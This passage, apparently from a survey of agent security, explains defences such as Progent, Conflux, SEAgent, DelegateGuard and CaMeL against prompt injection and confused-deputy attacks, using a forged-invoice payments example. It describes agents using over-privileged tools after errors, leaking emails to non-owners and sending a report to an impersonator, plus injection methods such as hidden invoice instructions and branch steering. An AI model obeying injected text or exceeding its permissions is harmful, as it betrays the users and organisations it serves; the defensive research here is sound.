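A developer knows what each tool does, and an administrator knows the company's rules, such as the weekly limit on payments, but neither knows what the clerk will ask the agent to do. Their policies therefore have to be broad enough for every task the agent might get, unless they write a separate policy for each task.

A model can write a policy for each task from the clerk's request, but then the company is relying on a model again. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that in Progent, people make errors in handwritten policies, and a model that updates a policy while reading hostile text may loosen it.

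Progent's May 2026 version deals with the second risk by separating the writing of a policy from its acceptance. A model writes the initial policy after seeing only the user's request and the list of tools. Later, when the agent has read something new, a model may propose a change. An SMT solver, a program that tests whether a logical formula can be satisfied, then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

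*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A change that only removes permissions takes effect without approval, but any change that would allow even one new call needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. An injected instruction may mislead the model that writes the policies, but it can't add a permission unless the approver accepts the change.

The 1.0% result doesn't depend on this guarantee, because the approver in the main experiments accepted every request, to simulate a careless user. The protection came from the initial policy, which cut the attack success rate to 2.5% without any updates, and from a policy-writing model that the attacks usually failed to manipulate. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer's workload was manageable on these tasks.

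In the safest arrangement, the administrator sets a ceiling on permissions that no task can exceed, and the model chooses a narrower policy beneath it. Progent supports this with fixed general policies that take priority over task-specific ones. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling for the whole task before any text from the code repository is available. Any helper agents get their authority from within that ceiling.

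For the payments agent, the company should set the register of accounts, the weekly limit, the ban on outside email and the rules for approving changes before the model opens the inbox. Progent assumes that the clerk's request is safe, but Zhu and colleagues warn that users sometimes paste untrusted text into their requests. If the clerk pastes in the forged invoice, its hidden instruction reaches the policy-writing model before any policy exists, but any limits the administrator has already set would still apply.

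### Telling a model to use less privilege

A simpler approach would be to leave all the tools in place and tell the model to choose the least powerful one that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how well models do this. They built 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and business. Each task came with six tools, three low-privilege and three high-privilege, and any of them could complete it. The low-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. An agent had up to five turns, and it failed if it used a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one.

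Six of the 11 models failed in more than 30% of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest failure rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures were much more common after tool errors. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only five cases, but did so in 13 more after trying one low-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two. A test in which every tool worked the first time would have missed most of GPT-5.2's failures.

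Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues gave two small models extra safety training, with these results:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Over-privileged tool use, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0% → 79.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

This makes sense, because a model doesn't learn to recognise choosing an unnecessarily powerful tool for an honest task as harmful. A written instruction to prefer low privileges helped somewhat, but it helped less after tools had failed. Training aimed directly at the problem worked better and brought Qwen3-8B down to 27%, with little loss of general ability.

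These tests were simulations, and the models' choices caused no harm. An agent that tries a stronger tool after two errors may be doing what many people would do, which is a reason to be wary of leaving that tool available. If the software withholds the tool, the agent can't misuse it, however many errors it encounters. But the agent will then get stuck when the weaker tools can't do the job.

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can use to carry out a procedure, and anyone can publish one. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for tracking hours of focused work. If the user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill's instructions also direct the agent to collect details of the computer and send them to an outside account.

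SkillScope maps the actions in a skill, generates tasks that would trigger the suspicious ones, and runs each task with and without the action. It counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request didn't authorise it or the task succeeds without it. Language models make several of these judgements, but they agreed well with human reviewers. On 200 human-labelled skills, SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. It identified 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%, as over-privileged.

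SkillScope then rewrites the skill so that the agent takes the risky action only when the user's task calls for it. On the labelled set, this cut the number of over-privileged actions, counted separately for each task, from 472 to 54, and the agent still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. When Wu and colleagues deleted the risky actions instead, the agent completed only 144 of those tasks.

The 54 remaining cases matter because part of the safeguard is an instruction in the skill's text, which works only if the model follows it. Wu and colleagues explain that the agent sometimes missed the restriction among the surrounding instructions. The rewritten skill makes the bad action less likely, but the agent may still have the file access and network connection needed to carry it out.

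Deletion removed each action from every task, including those that needed it. A policy engine could allow an upload during one task and block it during the next. The experiment didn't include that option, so the comparison with deletion shouldn't discourage companies from enforcing permissions.

### Restricting the model itself

*No More, No Less* applies the idea of least privilege in a different place. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, want to limit which computations a language model can perform for a given request. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices, that transform one set of values into another. The method replaces a matrix *W* with the product of two smaller ones, *B* and *A*, and uses only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

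*W*(*g*) = *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + … + *B*<sub>*g*</sub>*A*<sub>*g*</sub>.

Here *B*ᵢ is a column of *B* and *A*ᵢ is a row of *A*. A larger *g* makes more computations available, and the operator can change *g* for each request without retraining the model. In tests on small models, lower values of *g* hurt performance on hard problems more than on easy ones. Rauba and colleagues also restricted selected parts of a model with about half a billion parameters, which reduced its performance in chemistry and biology but not in the other subjects they measured.

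This could be useful when the knowledge itself is dangerous, such as how to make a weapon. It would do much less for the payments agent, because paying a fraudster takes the same skills as paying a supplier. Rauba and colleagues also say that users may be able to recover suppressed abilities through clever prompts or further training. A permission check doesn't have that weakness, because it blocks the forbidden call even if the model knows how to make it.

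### When nobody knows what the agent will need

Least privilege is easy to apply to the payments agent because its job hardly changes from week to week. Suppose instead that the clerk tells a general office assistant to deal with whatever a supplier has asked for in an email. From the clerk's instruction, we know only that the assistant must read the email. The supplier might want a copy of a contract or a corrected address, and each needs a different permission. Least privilege may seem impossible to apply if nobody can list the permissions in advance.

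The usual approach is to give an agent few permissions at first and let it request more. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this approach. Progent and MiniScope both use it. But as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, legitimate requests for more permissions arrive through the same channel as an attacker's. Someone has to tell them apart, which may be a lot of work. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope's confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

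Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, takes another approach, which limits what an agent's permissions can add up to. Parisel counts an agent's own permissions together with those of the agents it can significantly influence, for example by writing a file that another agent reads. The theory then measures how far apart these permissions lie in the organisation. If two resources first share a branch of the organisation chart at depth *D*, where the whole company is at depth 0, the distance between them is

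*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *F* runs from 1 to 2 and increases with sensitivity. In Parisel's worked example, two sensitive resources in different parts of the finance department are about 0.05 apart, while resources in two separate divisions are 0.875 apart. With a limit of 0.5, no agent could both alter audit evidence in one division and read legal records in the other. The theory also requires the company to authorise significant influence between agents, and it rules out certain dangerous combinations, such as one agent steering another that approves its access.

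An administrator can set these limits without predicting any particular task, which partly answers the objection. But the distance doesn't measure how harmful an action is. Reading a record and deleting it are zero distance apart, because both involve the same resource. The payments agent's original permissions might pass the distance test because they all fall within the finance department, even though they allow it to empty the bank account. Parisel offers a worked example but no experiments. The theory is more useful for finding dangerous combinations across agents than for deciding what one agent will need.

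Limiting the harm an agent can do takes less foresight than listing everything it will need to do. The company could write its payments policy without knowing which invoices would arrive, because it only had to know that the agent never needs to pay an unregistered account or send €900,000 in a week. A general assistant can have similar limits. It may need to read almost any file but never need to delete the accounts.

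Least privilege works less well when an agent's ordinary work requires the same broad access that an attacker would want. AISI, for example, couldn't easily have listed every site its test agents might need to download tools from. A short list of permitted sites would have blocked some legitimate downloads, but open access let the agents reach strangers.

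## Whose permissions apply when several people influence an action

The payments policy limits what the agent can do, but the limits are the same no matter who prompted the action. The policy allows a transfer to a registered supplier whether the request came from the clerk, from a colleague who has no authority over payments, or from a sentence in an invoice. A program that uses its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy.

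### The confused deputy

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing file. When one user chose the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

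According to Hardy, the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and could not keep them apart. A list of forbidden file names would have needed constant updating and would have blocked some legitimate requests. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which work like tickets. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing its name, so a user without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

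The payments agent becomes a confused deputy when it reads a supplier's invoice. The supplier can't make transfers from the company's account, but the agent can, and the invoice supplies the amount and the account number, much as the user's command supplied the file name. Tickets would help less here than at Tymshare, because the compiler's code fixed which ticket went with which output, whereas an agent's model chooses each time, after reading text that an attacker may have written.

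Agents with real email accounts have used their access on behalf of strangers. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email, chat and unrestricted use of a computer, and had 20 researchers try to break them over two weeks. The agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, and one handed over a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a social security number but later disclosed the whole email that contained it. These are case studies of agents with no tool restrictions, so we can't infer from them how often such failures happen elsewhere.

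### Four possible rules

The software could check a proposed action against the agent's own permissions, the user's, the overlap of the two, or the overlap of everyone whose information influenced the action. Suppose the payments agent may make payments but not delete records, the clerk may do both, and neither a warehouse worker nor a supplier may do either. The four rules then give different results:

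| Whose permissions count | Warehouse worker asks for a payment | Clerk asks for a deletion | Clerk asks for a payment based on a supplier's invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| The user's | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Overlap of user and agent | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Overlap of user, agent and everyone else with influence | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

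The first and third rules are both in common use. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, a guide for programmers, calls them application permissions and delegated permissions. In its example, an application has delegated permission to read every file on behalf of a user called Tom, but it can read only the files that Tom could already open.

If a system checks only the agent's permissions, a user can get the agent to do things the user isn't allowed to do (the confused deputy problem). In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the agent can access the personnel database but the user can't, and the user asks the agent for everyone's salaries. Checking only the user's permissions prevents this, but it also gives the agent every power the user has, including deletion. Allowing only actions that both the user and the agent have permission to take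 solves both problems.

However, none of the first three rules accounts for the supplier. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses "confused deputy" for this case too, where injected text causes an agent to use its legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose.

The fourth rule predates language models. In *Access Control based on Execution History*, Abadi and Fournet (2003) studied software that mixes trusted and untrusted code. The usual safeguard checked the rights only of code in the current chain of calls, so it ignored code that had already finished. A trusted program could ask an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file, receive the name of the password file instead, and delete that file. Abadi and Fournet proposed limiting the program to the rights shared by all the code that had run, which would block the deletion. An invoice is like the plug-in because its account number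 stays in the conversation after the agent has read it.

### How Conflux applies the fourth rule

Privilege escalation usually means gaining the use of a permission that one doesn't have. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt define it for agents as an action influenced by anyone who lacks permission for it. Their system, Conflux, is meant to prevent this:

1. When the agent reads something, the software adds the recorded authors to a list of principals who have influenced the run. Anything the agent produces inherits the whole list.
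2. When the model proposes an action, the software also adds the sources of any arguments that matter for authority, such as the account to pay.
3. If the list is empty or includes an unknown author, the software blocks the action.
4. Otherwise it looks up everyone on the list in the organisation's access-control system, and allows the action only if they all currently have permission.

If *D* is the list for action *a*, and *P*(*u*, *a*) means that principal *u* now has permission for *a*, the last step requires

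*P*(*u*, *a*) for every *u* in *D*.

Reading more can therefore only reduce what the agent may do. Separate checks, such as one for consent, can block an action that passes this test but can't allow one that fails it.

In the paper's main example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in a report by Ben. Ben has influenced the update, even though his report supplies only one value and doesn't determine which tool the agent uses or which record it changes. Conflux allows the update only if Ava and Ben both have permission to make it. If Ben writes reports but has no access to customer records, Ava's request fails, even if the report is accurate.

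For the forged invoice, the list contains the clerk, who is allowed to make payments, and an outsider, who isn't. Conflux therefore blocks the payment, but it also blocks the other 39 payments, because the genuine suppliers aren't allowed to make payments either.

Giving the genuine suppliers permission wouldn't be enough. The agent reads the whole inbox before it pays anyone, so all 40 senders, including the fraudster, would be on the list for every payment. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order in which an agent reads and acts, or reading a risky document in a separate branch. The company could handle each invoice in its own run, so that the fraudster could influence only one payment. No reading order helps when an action needs information from someone who lacks permission for that action.

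### What the theorem assumes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that Conflux's rule prevents privilege escalation under five assumptions:

- Every action within the rule's scope goes through the check.
- The records identify everyone whose input influenced the model's proposal or the action, and copied text keeps its original authors.
- The software applies the rule correctly.
- The software repeats the check just before acting, using current permissions, and carries out exactly the action it checked.
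- The list of influencing principals is known and not empty.

For the core of the proof, let *I* be the set of principals who actually influenced the action. If the records are accurate, *I* ⊆ *D*. The rule allows the action only if everyone in *D* has permission, so everyone in *I* must have it too.

Most of the difficulty is in keeping records good enough for *I* ⊆ *D* to hold. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt call this condition the most contestable assumption and describe a case where it fails. An attacker who controls a gateway forwards a trusted person's message and withholds another that conflicts with it. In the payments example, someone who controlled the mail server could hide a supplier's email cancelling an invoice. The records would list only the supplier, although the attacker had caused the payment.

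Even with perfect records, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a permitted payment has a safe amount or recipient, so those need their own rules. The theorem also excludes messages, so it doesn't cover the theft of the supplier ledger by email. Conflux handles messages through separate checks on consent and on who may see what.

There is little experimental evidence for Conflux so far. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt report runs on AgentDojo, but these were read-only, so they can't show whether Conflux stops harmful actions in practice or how much useful work it prevents. In their other tests, they searched small formal models for violations, which checks the logic rather than a working product.

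### A mandatory access control framework

Another 2026 system relies on broad categories instead of looking up each author. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's task needs. This definition and Conflux's each cover actions that the other doesn't. Paying a genuine invoice is escalation under Conflux's definition, because the supplier can't authorise payments, but here it is part of the clerk's task. If the agent misreads the clerk's request to "clear" some invoices and deletes them, it has exceeded the task, but Conflux would not count this as escalation if the clerk had permission to delete them.

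The SEAgent system enforces general rules because nobody can list the minimum actions for every task in advance. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy binds every program. SEAgent builds a graph of the information flowing between users, agents, tools and databases, with labels on each item such as "unfiltered" or "highly sensitive". Before a tool call runs, it searches the graph for forbidden paths. One policy blocks sensitive actions that change something if unfiltered outside text has reached the agent. Another stops an unverified agent from using a sensitive tool, even through a trusted agent. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.

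Attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. In an extended version of InjecAgent, another such benchmark, attacks succeeded 7% to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack, and never against SEAgent.

Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, in two versions. On the original multi-turn conversations, SEAgent's average accuracy in choosing tools and arguments was 68%, compared with 73% for the unprotected agent. SEAgent scored only 50% on tasks that needed two tools, where the unprotected agent scored 74%, but it did better than the unprotected agent on tasks that needed three or more. When the researchers condensed each conversation into a single request, the two agents' scores stayed within eight percentage points of each other,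 and SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

Those two errors suggest that few API-Bank tasks involve acting on outside text, which is the payments agent's whole job. Its inbox is unfiltered and `pay` is highly sensitive, so SEAgent's standard policy would probably block every invoice. The company could set the software to ask the clerk instead, but the clerk would then get about 40 questions a week.

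There is less evidence for the protection against confused deputies. Ji and colleagues tested it in a single case study and switched enforcement off in their larger multi-agent test. They also assume that agents exceed their authority only when hostile input prompts them to, but the AISI incident is a clear counterexample.

### Suppliers who can never authorise a payment

The obvious objection to the strict overlap is that it blocks the agent's legitimate work along with the fraud. The agent can't pay an invoice without using what the supplier wrote, and an outside supplier has no authority over the company's bank account and probably never will.

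More precise records solve only part of this problem. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt compared ways of recording authorship in 351 simulated cases. When the software listed everyone who might have written a document, it blocked 35 of the 208 tasks that could be done securely. When it listed only the actual contributors, it blocked none. But a task counts as secure only if everyone who influences its actions has permission for them, so the 208 can't include tasks like paying a supplier's invoice, where the supplier influences the payment but has no permission to make it.

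The rule could instead treat each argument separately. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) proposes that a web page may determine the body of an email but not its recipient. Similarly, an invoice could determine the amount of a payment, but the account number would have to come from the company's register. This requires a label on each value as well as a list of authors for the run.

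Delegation is a more direct answer. The company could record a grant that lets a registered supplier's invoices trigger payments of up to €3,000 each, only to that supplier's registered account, until the end of the year. Genuine invoices within the limit would go through. The forged one would fail because the fraudster has no grant, and even if the records wrongly attributed the invoice to the supplier, the grant wouldn't cover the new account. A dishonest supplier could still inflate a €2,500 invoice to €3,000.

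Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider delegation secure when it is explicit, recorded and no broader than the authority of the person who grants it. Abadi and Fournet similarly let trusted code restore lost rights only through an explicit step. That step gives auditors a specific place to look when something goes wrong.

Conflux doesn't yet enable delegation at run time, though, and rejects requests for it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt specified delegation and checked it in small formal models, but the theorem doesn't cover it. An administrator could instead enter each supplier's permission in the access-control system by hand. That permission would cover payments in general, so separate rules would have to limit the amount and the account.

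Other systems do enforce delegation at run time, at least when one agent passes authority to another. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses grants that specify the holder, the purpose, the kinds of data, the operations, the permitted destinations and how many times the authority can be passed on. A new grant can never be broader than the one it comes from, and revoking a grant cancels all those derived from it.

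DelegateGuard blocked all 45 violations in its basic test and allowed all 45 legitimate actions, though Tran-Truong and colleagues point out that any correct implementation would do the same. In a harder test, which used a small open model in conversations with several turns, DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine, and the agents still completed every legitimate task.

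All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent's job was to post comments that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that delegation rules alone can't prevent such leaks. A check that doesn't examine a comment's content can't allow a harmless comment while blocking one that contains a secret.

Revoking permissions matters most in long tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that helper agents may keep running after their supervisor has stopped, so a change in permissions has to interrupt work already under way. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that checks every link in the chain of grants without relying on earlier results. In five of DelegateGuard's tests, the user cancelled a task before a helper agent acted. DelegateGuard blocked all five actions, while a fixed list of permitted destinations let them through.

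Delegation also makes the company depend on whoever writes the grants. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the initial grant, as someone might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the software enforced the grant exactly as written. The payments company would be taking a similar shortcut if it let suppliers update their bank details by email. This would save the accounts department some work, but anyone who could pass as a supplier could redirect that supplier's payments.

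## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

The safeguards described so far check a tool call after the model has made it, when the model has already read the forged invoice. Another approach keeps the invoice's text away from the model that chooses the actions.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. This principle also covers what the agent writes, since a link in an answer can leak data. They think a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to meet this standard reliably, so they deliberately chose designs that can't do some kinds of task.

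### Six design patterns

The first five of their six patterns run roughly from least to most flexible. The sixth deals with a different problem, hostile text in the user's own request.

1. In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A customer service bot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Hostile text in the results can't alter anything the agent does, because the agent doesn't read it.
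2. In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data, and the software holds it to the list. If the user wants today's schedule sent to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and write one email. A hostile calendar entry can't add a second email, but it can rewrite the text of the first.
3. In map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a narrow answer, such as a number or a yes or no. A second step combines the answers. When the task is to collect a month's invoices, a hostile file can pass itself off as an invoice but can't affect how the agent treats the other files.
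4. In the dual-model pattern, a planner model calls the tools without seeing untrusted text, and a reader model sees the text but can't call tools. An attacker can still alter the values that the reader extracts.
5. In code-then-execute, the planner writes a complete program, which ordinary software then runs. An attacker can alter values here too, and the altered values may decide which of the program's existing branches runs.
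6. In context minimisation, the software deletes the user's request once the agent has acted on it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's bot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and then writes the quote from the results without seeing the request again. The customer can still influence the query.

### The dual-model pattern

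The software developer Simon Willison proposed the fourth pattern with an email assistant in mind. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) divides the work among two models and a controller. The planner model takes the user's instructions and chooses actions. The reader model handles any text that a stranger may have written, and Willison assumes it could "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary software that runs the tools, stores the results and passes material between the two models.

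If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are as follows:

1. The planner asks for the latest email and names a variable, `$VAR1`, to hold it.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the planner.
3. The planner asks the reader to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends this to the reader.
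4. The controller stores the reader's summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planner that the summary is ready.
5. The planner asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user, and the controller fills in the summary.

If an email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, the instruction reaches only the reader model, which can't delete anything. This works as long as no free text from the reader gets back to the planner, even after passing through other models. Willison allows an exception when the reader has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list before showing it to the planner.

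Willison described the drawbacks under the heading "This solution is pretty bad". The system is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner wastes all the effort. It also does not protect against hostile text that a user pastes into a request.

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The reader has to extract the address, so a hostile instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker even though the planner worked correctly.

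### A program that the planner writes in advance

The same researchers built CaMeL, which follows the code-then-execute pattern. Willison's planner chooses one action at a time, whereas CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a whole program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. As *SPA* (2026) explains, the planner never receives the values the program produces as it runs, so those values can't change the program.

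To get information from untrusted text, the program calls the reader and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address. CaMeL's interpreter stores the answer as a variable. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it also records where each value came from and who may read it, so that rules can block a suspicious value, such as the changed address, before a tool uses it.

The arrangement also helps protect privacy. Reading is easier than planning, so a company could plan with a large model in the cloud and read with a small one on its own machines. The cloud provider would see the clerk's request but none of the invoices.

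Suppose the clerk types "Pay this week's invoices". The planner might write this simplified program:

```
1  messages = read_inbox(folder="Invoices", period="this week")
2  for message in messages:
3      invoice = ask_reader("Find the supplier, amount and account",
                            message, answer_type=Invoice)
4      pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
5  show_user("Invoices paid:", count(messages))
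```

Line 1 fetches the 40 messages, including the forgery. The planner has already finished, so it doesn't receive them. Line 2 makes the interpreter repeat lines 3 and 4 for each message.

In line 3, the reader receives one message and fills in the supplier, amount and account. When it reads the forgery, it also reads the hidden instruction to email the supplier ledger to an outside address. Even if the reader tries to obey, it has no tools and can return only those three fields. No line of the program opens a file or sends an email, so the ledger isn't sent.

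Line 4 then pays €2,500 into the fraudster's account, which is listed on the forged invoice. Line 5 notifies the clerk that the agent has paid 40 invoices.

The design has prevented the larger loss, the theft of the ledger, but not the false payment. A different hidden instruction could do more damage by telling the reader to report an amount of €900,000, which is a valid number. The company would still need its weekly limit to block that payment.

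The planner could have written a safer program by replacing line 4 with two lines:

```
4      record = lookup_supplier(invoice.supplier)
5      pay(account=record.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

Now the invoice determines only which registered supplier the company pays and how much. The fraudster gets nothing, though the company may overpay a real supplier. But the design doesn't force the planner to write this version, and the clerk's request doesn't mention the register. The planner's other small choices matter too. If the program gave the reader all 40 messages at once, the forgery could change the values for all 40 payments.

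### How many attacks need an extra step

The value of a fixed program depends on how often attackers need an action that the program doesn't contain. The best count comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind several of the results for Progent, SEAgent and Conflux. It combines 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases.

The banking part has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill that the user has saved as a file, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker. Pairing each task with each goal gives 144 combinations. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the user and the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool it too.

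In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that in 97 of the 144 pairs, about two-thirds, the attack needs a tool call or a file that would never appear in a program for the user's task. For example, the user wants a summary of recent transactions and the attacker wants a transfer. Writing the program before reading any data is generally enough to defeat such attacks. In the other 47 pairs, the program could already contain everything the attacker needs, just as the payments program contains `pay`.

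Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on two models with its rules about data switched off, and only five of the 622 attacks that ran to completion succeeded. Three of the five were among the 282 runs where the program could have served the attacker, fewer than one might have expected from those 47 contests.

These results may reflect the choice of attacks more than the strength of the defence. AgentDojo's standard injection is an instruction to carry out another task first, which is the kind of attack that a fixed program handles best. A forged invoice with a plausible account number contains no instruction to do another task, so the results probably understate the danger to the payments agent.

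The other two successes came from the group of 97, where no attack should have succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner had to write its program without reading the file, so it included a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The attacker could therefore use any of the tools. If a clerk told the payments agent to follow whatever instructions were in the suppliers' emails, the planner could write the same kind of program.

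### Agents that operate a screen

The payments agent's tools do what their names suggest. An agent that operates a graphical interface clicks on screen coordinates, and the same click can log in or delete data, depending on what is displayed there. Such agents usually look at the screen after every step, but in this design the planner must not see it.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) worked around this by having CaMeL's planner predict what the screen might show. The program gets a description of the screen from the reader, then runs a yes-or-no check on the description, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter follows the branch that the planner wrote for that answer. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo's tasks. Roughly half of each program was fallbacks that a given run never used.

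The approach worked better than one might expect, but it needed several attempts. Foerster and colleagues tested it on 109 OSWorld benchmark tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. The protected agent completed 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) within five, though the higher figure assumes someone can tell which attempt worked. The planner's ability mattered more than that of the model operating the screen. On another set of 60 tasks, three quite different screen models all scored between 65% and 68% within five attempts.

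An attacker still can't add a step to the program. But misleading content on the screen can make the reading model return a false answer, and the program may then take a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and it defeated both extra checks they tried.

A later test found a much larger loss of utility. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) compared CaMeL for computer use with an undefended agent and with the paper's own system, SA-CUA, which lets the planner see part of the screen. SA-CUA first masks all web and document content, then reveals the parts that software rules identify as trusted, such as menus and text that only a site's operator can change.

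When the planner needs a value from a masked area, SA-CUA can reveal it after checking it against a trusted source. For example, a colleague's address in an email must match the entry in the user's contact book. The source must supply the expected answer without access to the value being checked, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't use injected text to get a false value accepted.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

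| Test | No defence | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack mixes a harmful instruction into the task's content | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
| Attack replaces a value that the task needs | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| 36 OSWorld tasks, no attack | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| 99 tasks on simulated websites, no attack | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

In each of the first two tests, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the undefended agent and never against the other two. At completing the user's task, SA-CUA came close to the undefended agent on the first test and beat it on the second, where an agent that accepts the false value usually fails the task. It did much worse on the tests without attacks, partly because some tasks depend on information that no trusted source can confirm. The masking is also very cautious. In a separate test with the same model, it hid all the free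 text that outsiders could have written, but also 62% of the trusted items on the screen.

Before SA-CUA starts a task, a classifier checks whether the user has described it precisely enough and sends back requests such as "follow the instructions on screen". This check would stop the request that defeated CaMeL in the banking test if the classifier recognised it as too vague, but the classifier can make mistakes.

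Seip and colleagues also tried ten of their hardest attacks on Anthropic's models without this kind of separation, but with Anthropic's own safety classifiers running. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks. A company might reasonably prefer that to an agent that completes half its tasks, but ten cases are too few to show which is the better choice. Two of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague by email, very close to what the fraudster tries on the payments agent.

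### Several agents working together

Companies often have one agent coordinate several specialised ones. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that running CaMeL on each agent doesn't protect the group. In the paper's example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants. The coordinator gets the details from a database agent, but an attacker has hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator then passes a summary to a messaging agent.

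The hidden instruction never reaches the planners of the first two agents. But the coordinator's program inserts the summary, which contains the attacker's words, into its message to the third agent. That agent's planner treats the whole message as a trusted request from its user, so it adds a step to its plan that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any group of two or more such agents is vulnerable to some request if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

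The remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each message between agents into two parts. One holds the instructions, which the receiving planner can read. The other holds anything that came from a tool, stored as variables that the planner can refer to but can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the protection doesn't rely on the coordinator following the rule.

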